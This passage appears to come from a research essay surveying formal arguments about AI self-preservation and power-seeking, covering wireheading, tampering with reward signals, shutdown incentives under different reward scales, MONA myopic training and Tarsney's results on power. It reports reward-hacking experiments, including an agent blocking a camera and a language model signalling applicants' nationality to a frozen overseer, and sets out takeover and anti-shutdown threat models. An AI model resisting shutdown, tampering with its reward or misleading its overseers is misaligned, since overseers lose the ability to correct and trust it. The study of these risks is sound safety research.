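Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Suppose the assistant just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently from one decision to the next. It is then paying an extra dollar a week for classes the owner can't attend, so by its own standards it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly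 this sequence of purchases. Pressure to change can also come from its makers, who would rather not own such an assistant, or from competition with agents that waste less.

Grace expects reforms of this sort to make an agent a more consistent version of what it was. An agent that trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed price, say twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. It would also pursue its aims more effectively, because it would stop working against itself. It is unclear how strong the pressure to reform is, and Grace notes that humans are still reliably inconsistent about some gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

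Grace's reply refutes the view that coherence arguments are empty, but it doesn't establish what an agent will care about. The assistant becomes better at getting money and memberships because it already wanted them. Grace says that a creature which values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no internal pressure to change, because its preferences are consistent. Similarly, an agent that cares only about performing certain actions could become perfectly coherent without gaining a reason to stay switched on. To predict self-preservation, one must first argue that the agent will care about outcomes, perhaps because its makers train it on tasks where only the outcome counts.

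### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, finds the missing assumption in the examples people use to explain coherence. In one example, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another and eventually returns to the first pizza. This seems self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza arrives in the end, but a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth is getting entertainment for a few cents.

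Byrnes calls the first kind of preference a preference about future states. It ranks courses of action by what the world is like after they finish, and in the central cases long after. All other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. In his example, a plan that takes control away from humans and later returns it would satisfy the goal "humans will eventually wind up in control", which concerns a future state, but not the goal "humans will remain in control".

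The difference is one of degree. Byrnes argues that an agent that behaves optimally with respect to the state of the world in ten years will almost certainly seek power, and that an observer could guess this without knowing which state it wants. An agent that cares about the next five seconds, and acquires new preferences every five seconds, looks much less like a planner. An agent that cares only about what it is doing right now doesn't look like a planner at all. But Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to have some preferences about the distant future, and that it could have other kinds of preferences at the same time, as people do.

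It isn't clear that the distinction holds. A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that states contain records. If a logbook lists everything that happens, a preference about how events unfold can be expressed as a preference about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replies with two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and it behaves like any other agent that wants a particular future. If nobody can tamper with it, the agent in effect cares about history, and the logbook is just the way its designers brought this about.

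The on/off example supports the commenter's point. Suppose the machine writes each screen into a permanent log, and rewards attach to the final state, including the log. The agent can now reach 513 final states instead of three, and the chance that switching off is optimal falls from 1/3 to 1/513, although its goals are still about states. If the log also records what the agent presses after shutdown, the chance rises to 1/2. Goals about states and goals about histories therefore differ mainly in how much of the past their descriptions include.

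Byrnes's hope and Turner's results are compatible because they concern different sets of goals. Byrnes hopes that preferences about what happens along the way will make an AI easier to control, and has in mind a few goals that somebody chooses on purpose. Turner finds that goals about whole observation histories favour survival more strongly than rewards on states do, but this result counts arbitrary goals, nearly all of which single out some peculiar sequence that only a functioning agent can produce. Moving from states to histories makes it possible to express "humans will remain in control", but it also makes a random goal much less likely to be compatible with human control.

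### Agents that maximise a signal

In the on/off example, the agent cannot change what the rewards are assigned to. An agent in the real world may be able to tamper with the sensor or program that determines its reward, which is known as wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the reward function still measures what its designers built it to measure, but that measure is a poor guide to what they wanted.

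Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would do this. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. They added a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to alter its observations before receiving them. They compared four agents that differ in what gives them utility and how they weight the future.

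| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward number in each observation | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | observations that indicate it has reached a set goal, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking those observations is quicker than earning them |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
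| Knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently, because its own fabrications teach it little |

For the reward-seeker, they give a threshold. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box yields more than P per step. Not using it yields less than Pr + (1 − P), even assuming the agent would earn full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values. If r is 0.5, any P above 2/3 is enough.

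So far the agents are immortal. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and introduce a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. In a simplified case, the only possible change replaces the reward-seeker with a simpleton program that always sets the reward to 0. While its code is intact, the reward-seeker can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Its total reward is then the number of steps its code survives, so the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

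This argument for self-preservation reaches the same conclusion whatever the designers meant the reward to encourage, because the agent no longer earns its reward by doing what they meant. It therefore doesn't depend on counting goals. It does assume that the agent plans over many steps, has learned that it can control the signal, and would lose reward if its code changed. The last assumption matters a great deal, because the agent would have no reason to resist a replacement program that also set the reward to 1. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems, though they think the simplified case has a more general meaning.

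In the simplified case, the reward-seeker can fake its reward and still receive real information about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker must replace what they observe, so they cannot watch for danger while they use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for somewhere safe, and could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it can't choose intelligently without it, but its goal requires more than survival. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI because it behaves as designed, but that is not a reason to think it would be safe for people.

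The result for the goal-seeker depends on how its goal is defined. Its utility function takes only observations, so faked observations satisfy it as well as real ones. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that only agents with reward signals are precisely analogous to the original wireheaded rats, which pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. He proposes a model-based utility function, which the agent applies to the state of the world as inferred from its observations. Such an agent can foresee that the delusion box would change what it sees but not the world, so it has no reason to use the box. Daniel Dewey made a related point about changes to the agent itself. If the agent judges a proposed change by the utility function it has before the change, it has no reason to rewrite that function to give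 the highest score. Omohundro's chess robot refuses to switch to checkers for the same reason.

These remedies remove only one of an agent's incentives for self-preservation. An agent that cares about the real world will not choose to delude itself, but it still needs to exist to do most of the things it wants. It also needs a way to acquire its utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose that the agent learn one by treating reward as evidence about what is valuable, rather than as valuable in itself. They then constrain the agent's actions to remove its incentive to corrupt that evidence. The constraint is defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs, and designers do not have to list which actions count as wireheading.

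### What a reward is evidence of

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that without such a constraint, an agent learning from reward faces an ambiguity. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world. The agent can attribute its past rewards either to the state of the world that satisfied people or to the arrival of the signal. These two hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the agent leaves the signal alone. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward the agent receives follows the signal even when the agent tampers with it. An agent that tests the two hypotheses will therefore come to favour interfering with the signal.

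The argument needs six assumptions, which in simplified form are as follows.

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including about where its rewards come from.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
- A test that separates the two hypotheses is cheap, whichever is true.
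- With a rich enough set of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control over its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the early assumptions work together. An agent currently receives 0.8 per step and thinks it only 1% likely that the signal itself is what counts. If the signal is not what counts, tampering for one step loses the agent at most 0.8. If it is, the agent can receive 1 per step from then on, a gain of 0.2 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is about 2.0 and the expected loss about 0.8, so the agent does better to test the hypothesis by tampering. Over 100 steps, the expected gain is only 0.2, so it does better to leave the signal alone. The break-even point is 396 steps. A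 stronger bias towards the intended hypothesis would raise it, and so would a larger loss from the test, for instance if people responded to the first sign of tampering by removing the agent for good.

Interfering with its reward would, by itself, only make the agent useless. The catastrophe comes from the agent protecting its control of the reward afterwards. People who might repair the system threaten that control, and the agent can always spend more resources on making it slightly more secure. A follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, states that under the six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind that plans over the long term would cause everyone to die. This goes further than Ring and Orseau, who show only that a reward-seeker would guard its code. The essay's conclusion depends heavily on the last two assumptions, which concern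 what is possible in the world and who would win a conflict, not the form of the goal.

For a designer, the third assumption seems the most open to challenge, because a learner's biases depend on how people build and train it. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions and raise concerns about each. One is myopia, where the agent looks only a short way ahead, and the arithmetic above suggests why this might help. Others are imitating humans, avoiding risk, inferring goals from human behaviour, and quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the better actions rather than always taking the best.

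Critics have also objected that an agent trained with reward need not care about reward, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still decline it. Cohen replies that an agent's reasons for pursuing reward don't change the consequences of pursuing it. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to a system that isn't pursuing reward at all. Such a system might still seek control of the reward channel to prevent anyone from using it to change the system's values. That would be an instance of Bostrom's goal-content integrity, and it would depend on the system having some other goal that extends into the future.

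Experiments with small systems show that agents sometimes take the reward signal even when a better option exists. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward that imitated the relief of bodily needs and had a provably capped total. In both tasks the agents relieved their needs and did not solve the task, although solving it was optimal at every setting checked. This behaviour resembles what Ring and Orseau predicted for reward-seekers, but Ring and Orseau's theory can't explain it, because the theory concerns agents that choose the best available plan and these agents had learned a worse one.

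## How reward scale, discounting and ceilings change the incentives

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protects its code because it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, while the program that would replace it gets 0. If every reward it could get were negative, the same agent would do better to let itself be replaced. So it helps to look at how the reward values within a single goal affect the incentive to survive before asking how many goals favour survival.

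### Positive and negative rewards

Suppose that shutdown gives zero reward forever and each step of operation earns 0.1. An agent that never shuts down has a return of 0.1/(1 − γ), which is positive for every discount factor γ below 1, so staying on is optimal. If each step earns −0.1 instead, the return is −0.1/(1 − γ), and the agent does best to shut down immediately. A reward of 100 per step leads to the same choice as 0.1, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

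Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same reversal in AIXI, the idealised agent from which Ring and Orseau started. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though its goal doesn't specify that reward.

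They then consider a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. AIXI's rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, so death is the worst possible outcome, but it becomes the best if the range is shifted to between −1 and 0.

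Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and its makers would not have to specify a forbidden behaviour in advance. They concede that a suicidal agent is dangerous and would need a fairly safe way to die. Negative rewards also don't remove instrumental goals. If its operators kept restarting the agent, it might have good reason to take control from them.

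An agent can also have a reason to survive without knowing what is dangerous. Suppose a learning agent initially thinks it equally likely that it is in a safe world or in one where it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. If it is still alive after 20 steps, it should put the probability of the dangerous world at only about 11%. It can never observe its own death, the one event that would prove the world dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course it actually follows, falls towards zero even when the true risk does not. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no such evidence about cliffs and may go on believing that they are deadly. So an agent with positive rewards always has a reason to avoid death, but it may take fewer and fewer precautions against a danger that it has survived by luck.

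### When adding a constant matters

These reversals conflict with a standard rule of reinforcement learning. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), for example, states that adding a constant to the reward does not affect the optimal policy. The rule holds if the terminal state carries its own reward at every step, because adding c to every reward then raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), whether the agent is working or switched off. If we subtract 1 from all three of the cleaning robot's rewards, including the one for Off, the robot still stays on only if γ is above 3/7.

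Adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy if the model ends at shutdown and counts nothing afterwards. The constant adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the total for an agent that runs for n steps, where γ is the discount factor, so a positive constant favours longer runs and a negative one favours shorter runs. For example, a robot that earns 1 for Working, 0 for Charging and nothing after shutdown stays on for any discount factor γ above zero. Subtracting 1 from the Working and Charging rewards makes it switch off at the first opportunity, whatever the value of γ.

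Whether "most reward functions" favour avoiding shutdown depends on how the reward for shutdown is set. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, the shutdown state, Off, has a reward like any other state, so drawing all rewards between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1 would not change how often shutdown is optimal. In their eight-state world, it would still be optimal about 24% of the time for an agent that maximises average reward. But if we fixed Off's reward at 0 and drew only the others at random, shutdown would almost never be optimal with positive draws and almost always be optimal with negative ones. The theorems assume that shutdown is as likely as any other state to receive a high reward, which is not true in many ordinary training set-ups.

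The problem comes up in practice when a system learns its reward function from human preferences. People's choices between equally long courses of action show which they prefer, but not where zero lies on the reward scale. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that an arbitrary constant in what the system has learned can then change whether ending the task is desirable. Its remedy is to include steps after termination in the training data and give them a reward of 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the same remedy but notes that the remedy assumes people regard the time after termination as worthless. That assumption could be wrong, for instance if finishing one task frees the agent to start another.

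If an agent receives a one-off reward at shutdown, the scale of its other rewards also matters. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 2 and each step of operation gives 0.1. With γ = 0.9, staying on forever is worth only 1, so the agent shuts down, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth 10, so the agent stays on. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) proves that, in predictable environments with a constant reward, a badly chosen terminal value can make a discounting agent rank courses of action in exactly the opposite order to an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting.

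### How long an agent will invest

Most instrumental goals cost something now and pay off later. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step for ever, or spend k steps earning nothing while it gathers resources and then earn 10 per step for ever. The first option is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second 10γᵏ/(1 − γ). The investment is therefore worthwhile only if

10γᵏ > 1

which means that k must be less than log 10 / log(1/γ). The table gives the longest worthwhile investment for this prize and for one a hundred times larger.

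| Discount rate γ | Longest investment for 10 per step | Longest investment for 1,000 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 steps | 9 steps |
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 65 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 687 steps |

How long an agent will give up reward to gain power depends far more on its discount factor γ and the length of a time step than on the size of the later reward. Raising that later reward from 10 to 1,000 times the ordinary level only about triples the time the agent is willing to wait. At γ = 0.9, a plan that took 200 steps would have to multiply the agent's reward by about 1.4 billion to be worthwhile. If a step is one second, an agent with γ = 0.99 will not give up four minutes of ordinary reward for a tenfold increase.

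Bostrom agrees that a very high rate of time preference (γ close to 0 in this notation) could stop even an unopposed superintelligence from developing a technology. Mild discounting need not eventually halt expansion, even though the discount on future resources grows exponentially and the speed of light prevents the agent's resources from growing as fast. This is because, as Bostrom points out, the agent also discounts the resources it will spend on later expansion. Whether a probe is worth launching still depends on the delay before it returns anything. If that delay is 50 years and γ is 0.9 per year, each probe must return almost 200 times the resources spent on it. An agent that rejects the first launch on these terms will reject later ones for the same reason, while an agent that accepts it may keep launching probes indefinitely.

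At γ = 0 the agent values only its immediate reward, so it won't spend even one step preparing for later rewards. For example, it won't spend a step disabling an off switch that someone might use later. It can still prefer to stay on, though. If working now gives a reward of 0.1 and switching itself off gives 0, it keeps working.

### Training agents to be short-sighted

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately trains each action only on the reward for that action, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds to this reward an estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

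One of their experiments is a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can get both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, so whether the agent learned to do it depended on how many steps ahead it was trained to consider. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without tampering at some horizons.

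The same thing happened with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made writing the program trivial. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better when judged by tests the model had not written.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward, but not later states or rewards. The present reward includes the overseer's estimate, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The estimate also must not depend on what the action leads to, because that would reintroduce long-term incentives through the reward. In a task about loan applications, the researchers had a frozen model finish each case and used the result as the estimate. The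 agent learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model picked up the hint.

A MONA agent would, however, find it hard to discover a move like AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They also stress that it removes a training incentive but does not guarantee that the trained model has no long-term aims.

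Other researchers want agents to handle long tasks better, which favors longer horizons. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses hindsight about whole attempts to decide which individual actions deserve credit, and reports fast and stable training on long tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward exploitation may become more pronounced over longer horizons, because a model can then use a series of intermediate steps instead of a single shortcut, but leaves testing this to future work. Agents that can work for days are commercially valuable, so developers are unlikely to choose a short horizon merely because it is safer.

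### What a ceiling does

A bid for power usually involves risk as well as delay, and how much risk an agent should accept depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed 1. A safe option is worth 0.99, and a bid for power is worth 0.999 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent should make the bid only if its probability of success p satisfies 0.999p > 0.99, so it accepts at most a 0.9% risk of failure. If another agent's utility rises linearly with resources, so that the safe option is worth 1, success 1,000 and failure 0, that agent accepts any risk of failure up to 99.9%.

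A ceiling discourages gambling for power only if the agent can get close to it safely and has a lot to lose. If the best safe option were worth only 0.5, the capped agent would accept a risk of almost 50%. If failure left it with 0.98 instead of 0, it would accept a risk of about 47% even with a safe option worth 0.99. A utility function that gives 1 for controlling half the galaxy and 0 for everything else also has a ceiling, but an agent with that function would take any chance of gaining that control.

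*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value wealth in a way that meets these conditions. Its main example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. No fortune is worth more than 1, and $394 is already worth about 0.98. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it practically everything, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it if it cooperates. Rebellion is worth 0.5, and a promise of $394 is worth very slightly more, so it cooperates. With the same chance of victory, an AI that valued resources linearly would want a guaranteed payment of more than half the universe.

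No payment works if the AI thinks victory is more likely than payment, since a promise can never be worth more than the probability that people keep it. The proposal is therefore aimed at systems that still have some doubt about winning, not at extremely powerful ones. A low ceiling reduces the appeal of conquest, but too much risk aversion can make small, safe thefts more appealing than cooperation. With 0.1 in place of 0.01 in the formula, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

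This utility function also has no floor, so sufficiently bad outcomes can outweigh everything else. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with this attitude to risk that cares only about human welfare. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raises the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. The paper responds that a paid AI could use its money to soften a catastrophe, and that developers should not combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

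The possibility of shutdown can also change an agent's attitude to risk, even when its utility function is linear. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies agents whose activity ends when their resources run out, and finds that this can make them more cautious or more reckless than the people they act for. For example, an agent with one dollar left may turn down a favourable bet because losing would shut it down and end its earnings, while its owner, who has plenty of money, would take the bet.

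### Whether a capped agent would ever stop

Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips has a ceiling on its utility, but it can still gain from every check because its *expected* utility may never reach that ceiling. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has made its paperclips, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. Its expected utility rises from 0.99 to 0.995, then to 0.9975, and so on, by a smaller amount each time.

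Bostrom's argument shows that resources keep some value for a capped agent, but not that the agent will take risks to get them. Once the agent sees only a one-in-a-million chance that it has missed its paperclip target, further checking can add at most a millionth to its expected utility. If a failed attempt to seize more computers would mean losing the paperclips, it should reject any attempt with more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But the paperclips might well survive the agent's defeat, in which case it has very little to lose by trying. The argument is strongest for an agent powerful enough to acquire more resources safely, or for one whose achievements would outlast it.

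A deadline blocks the argument more reliably than a ceiling does. If the goal is that ten paperclips exist at noon today, nothing the agent does after noon can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to recount them then. The agent might still seize resources in the morning, but it has little time to use them.

### Adding up utility across regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask whether an agent would leave alone a part of the world that it doesn't care about. This is the model with separate regions and fixed rules for resources that Tarsney criticised. Each region has a state, and the agent chooses an action in every region at every time step. Some actions are available only if the agent allocates certain resources to the region, and some produce new resources. At the end, the agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions'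 final states:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. People might live in such a region.

The central notion is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that yields new resources without using up any that the agent put in. Solar panels are the intended example, since they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. The formal definition is stricter and requires every step to give back at least what it took. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

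Suppose a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and an optimal strategy leaves enough spare resources to carry it out. The first theorem shows that at least one optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. The agent might have no use for those resources, so this shows only that it *may* extract them. If the resources would also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, the second theorem shows that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares slightly about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 in the other regions without touching a forest and 12 with the forest's timber, and the state of the forest can change the agent's utility by at most 1. Since 12 is more than 10 + 1, every optimal strategy takes something from the forest. If the state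 of the forest could change the agent's utility by as much as 3, the theorem would not apply.

The proofs take only a few lines, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the results will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The results depend almost entirely on the condition that more resources lead to a strictly better outcome. Adding up utility across regions matters less, because the second theorem would hold for any utility function that ignored the region in question. Only the third theorem needs the sum, to weigh damage in one region against gains in another.

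Their toy example shows where the condition comes from. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on one region and the others contain enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it values the region, it still leaves at most one 0 there, because it sets the bits to 1 or burns them for energy to use elsewhere. In both cases, the region's original contents survive only by coincidence.

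A ceiling changes this result. Suppose the agent cares about one region of four bits, all 0, and is indifferent to a second region of the same size. If it wants as many 1s as possible, it burns the whole second region and sets all four of its own bits to 1. If two 1s are enough, it can burn two of its own bits and use the energy to flip the other two. Burning the second region is still optimal, by the first theorem, but leaving it alone is now optimal too. Bostrom's argument about extra certainty doesn't favor either option, because nothing in the model is uncertain.

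Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to people on Earth. They argue that an agent that wants more energy can take it from both Earth and space, so the far greater supply in space isn't enough to show that it would leave Earth alone. One would have to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They doubt this, given that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The model predicts that the agent will trade with people when trade yields more than force, but they expect force to yield more for a sufficiently powerful agent.

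The weakest part of the model is its treatment of the costs in that comparison. The agent's utility depends only on the final state, so it doesn't matter to the agent how long an investment takes to yield a return. Its actions in one region can affect another only by changing its stock of resources, so people in a region it has stripped can't retaliate elsewhere unless a modeller writes their response into the rules. The agent is also not part of the world it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only crudely, as a state after which its actions have no effect. These omissions hardly matter for a patient agent with no ceiling on its utility and no serious opposition. But the theorem's condition may be false for an agent that discounts heavily, can get most of what it wants in its own region, or might lose a fight.

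## What random utility functions imply about choice

Most of the arguments so far give the agent's goal a particular structure, such as rewards that add up over time or utility that adds up across regions. Tarsney and Gallow instead assume only that the agent maximises expected utility, draw its utility function at random, and work out what it would probably choose. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses, while Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or resources. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as an outcome.

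### Lotteries and random agents

In Tarsney's decision trees, every path ends in one of a finite list of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each node where it has a choice, and may randomise. Each strategy produces a lottery, or probability distribution, over the outcomes. So every subtree (the part of the tree beyond a given node) has a set of available lotteries, and an expected-utility maximiser values the subtree at the highest expected utility among them.

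To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, Tarsney draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions.

- It is symmetric: all the members of an orbit, in Turner and colleagues' sense, are equally likely.
- It is regular: every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals to speak of.

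A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser with a utility function drawn in this way. It chooses at random between equally good options and is certain that its utilities will never change. Very different distributions satisfy the conditions, including independent uniform draws and a distribution under which nearly every agent strongly prefers one outcome and is almost indifferent among the rest.

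Suppose we rank subtrees, for instance by how much power they give the agent. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between any two subtrees is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

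### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| Notion of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
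| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose one position lets the agent have outcome A or B, and another lets it have A, B or C. The second can't be worse, because it includes every outcome the first offers. If C is the agent's favourite, the second position is strictly better. Otherwise the two are equally good and the agent picks between them at random. If no two outcomes have the same utility, C is the favourite one time in three, so the agent chooses the second position with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

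The general proof follows the same steps and uses some geometry to show that the extra lottery is sometimes the best. An agent can randomise between strategies, so the set of lotteries available to it is convex, with no gaps or dents. If the stronger position offers a lottery that the weaker one lacks, a flat surface can therefore separate that lottery from everything in the weaker position. This surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above every lottery in the weaker position. Small changes to the function don't disturb this ranking, so a region of utility functions gives the same ranking, and by regularity that region has positive probability.

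To illustrate interiority, suppose the weaker position offers only one lottery, with a 60% chance of A and 20% each for B and C. The stronger position lets the agent start from this lottery and move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. The agent almost surely prefers some outcome to another, and every outcome has a positive probability that can be reduced, so the agent can improve on the original lottery and will choose the stronger position whatever its goal is. This notion is very demanding, though. No position can be stronger in this sense than one that lets the agent rule out even one outcome for certain, because probabilities can't go below zero.

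If the stronger position instead starts from a 60% chance of B, with 20% each for A and C, an agent that cares mostly about A will prefer the weaker position, so the convergence is no longer absolute. With independent uniform utilities, a random agent chooses the stronger position about 54% of the time. Tarsney proves that this figure is above one half for every permitted distribution.

Even this small majority can vanish if the stronger position merely contains a relabelled copy of the weaker one. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to a single lottery, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for A, B and C. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the single lottery into the first of these two, so going down gives the agent more power. But C has the same probability in all three lotteries, and both lower lotteries make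 B more likely and A less likely than the upper one does. The second lower lottery therefore helps only agents that prefer B to A, who would go down even without it. Agents that prefer A go up, and the two preferences are equally common, so neither direction is chosen more often.

Tarsney suggests that these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing. A living agent could presumably do nothing too, so it has that lottery and usually others. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money or energy might let an agent improve its prospects in every direction, though he admits that this stretches the model further.

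If one position is stronger than another in the sense of interiority, any random agent would accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome in order to get the stronger position. If it is stronger only in the sense of inclusion, an agent might accept such a risk but need not.

However, real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options, but defends the results as idealisations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games.

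### An easily pleased agent and one that is hard to please

We can't fix this by finding a measure that scores every position and predicting that a random agent will tend to choose whichever position scores higher. Tarsney proves, from his three conditions alone, that no measure makes this prediction correct, including the agent's average ability to bring about any given event.

With ten possible outcomes, the agent can eliminate one on the first branch, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. On the second branch, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so its favourite has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each.

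An easily pleased agent assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other nine. On the first branch it eliminates the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. On the second it gets 11/12, or 0.917, so it takes the first branch. A hard-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/9, or 0.111, on the first branch and 3/12, or 0.25, on the second, so it takes the second.

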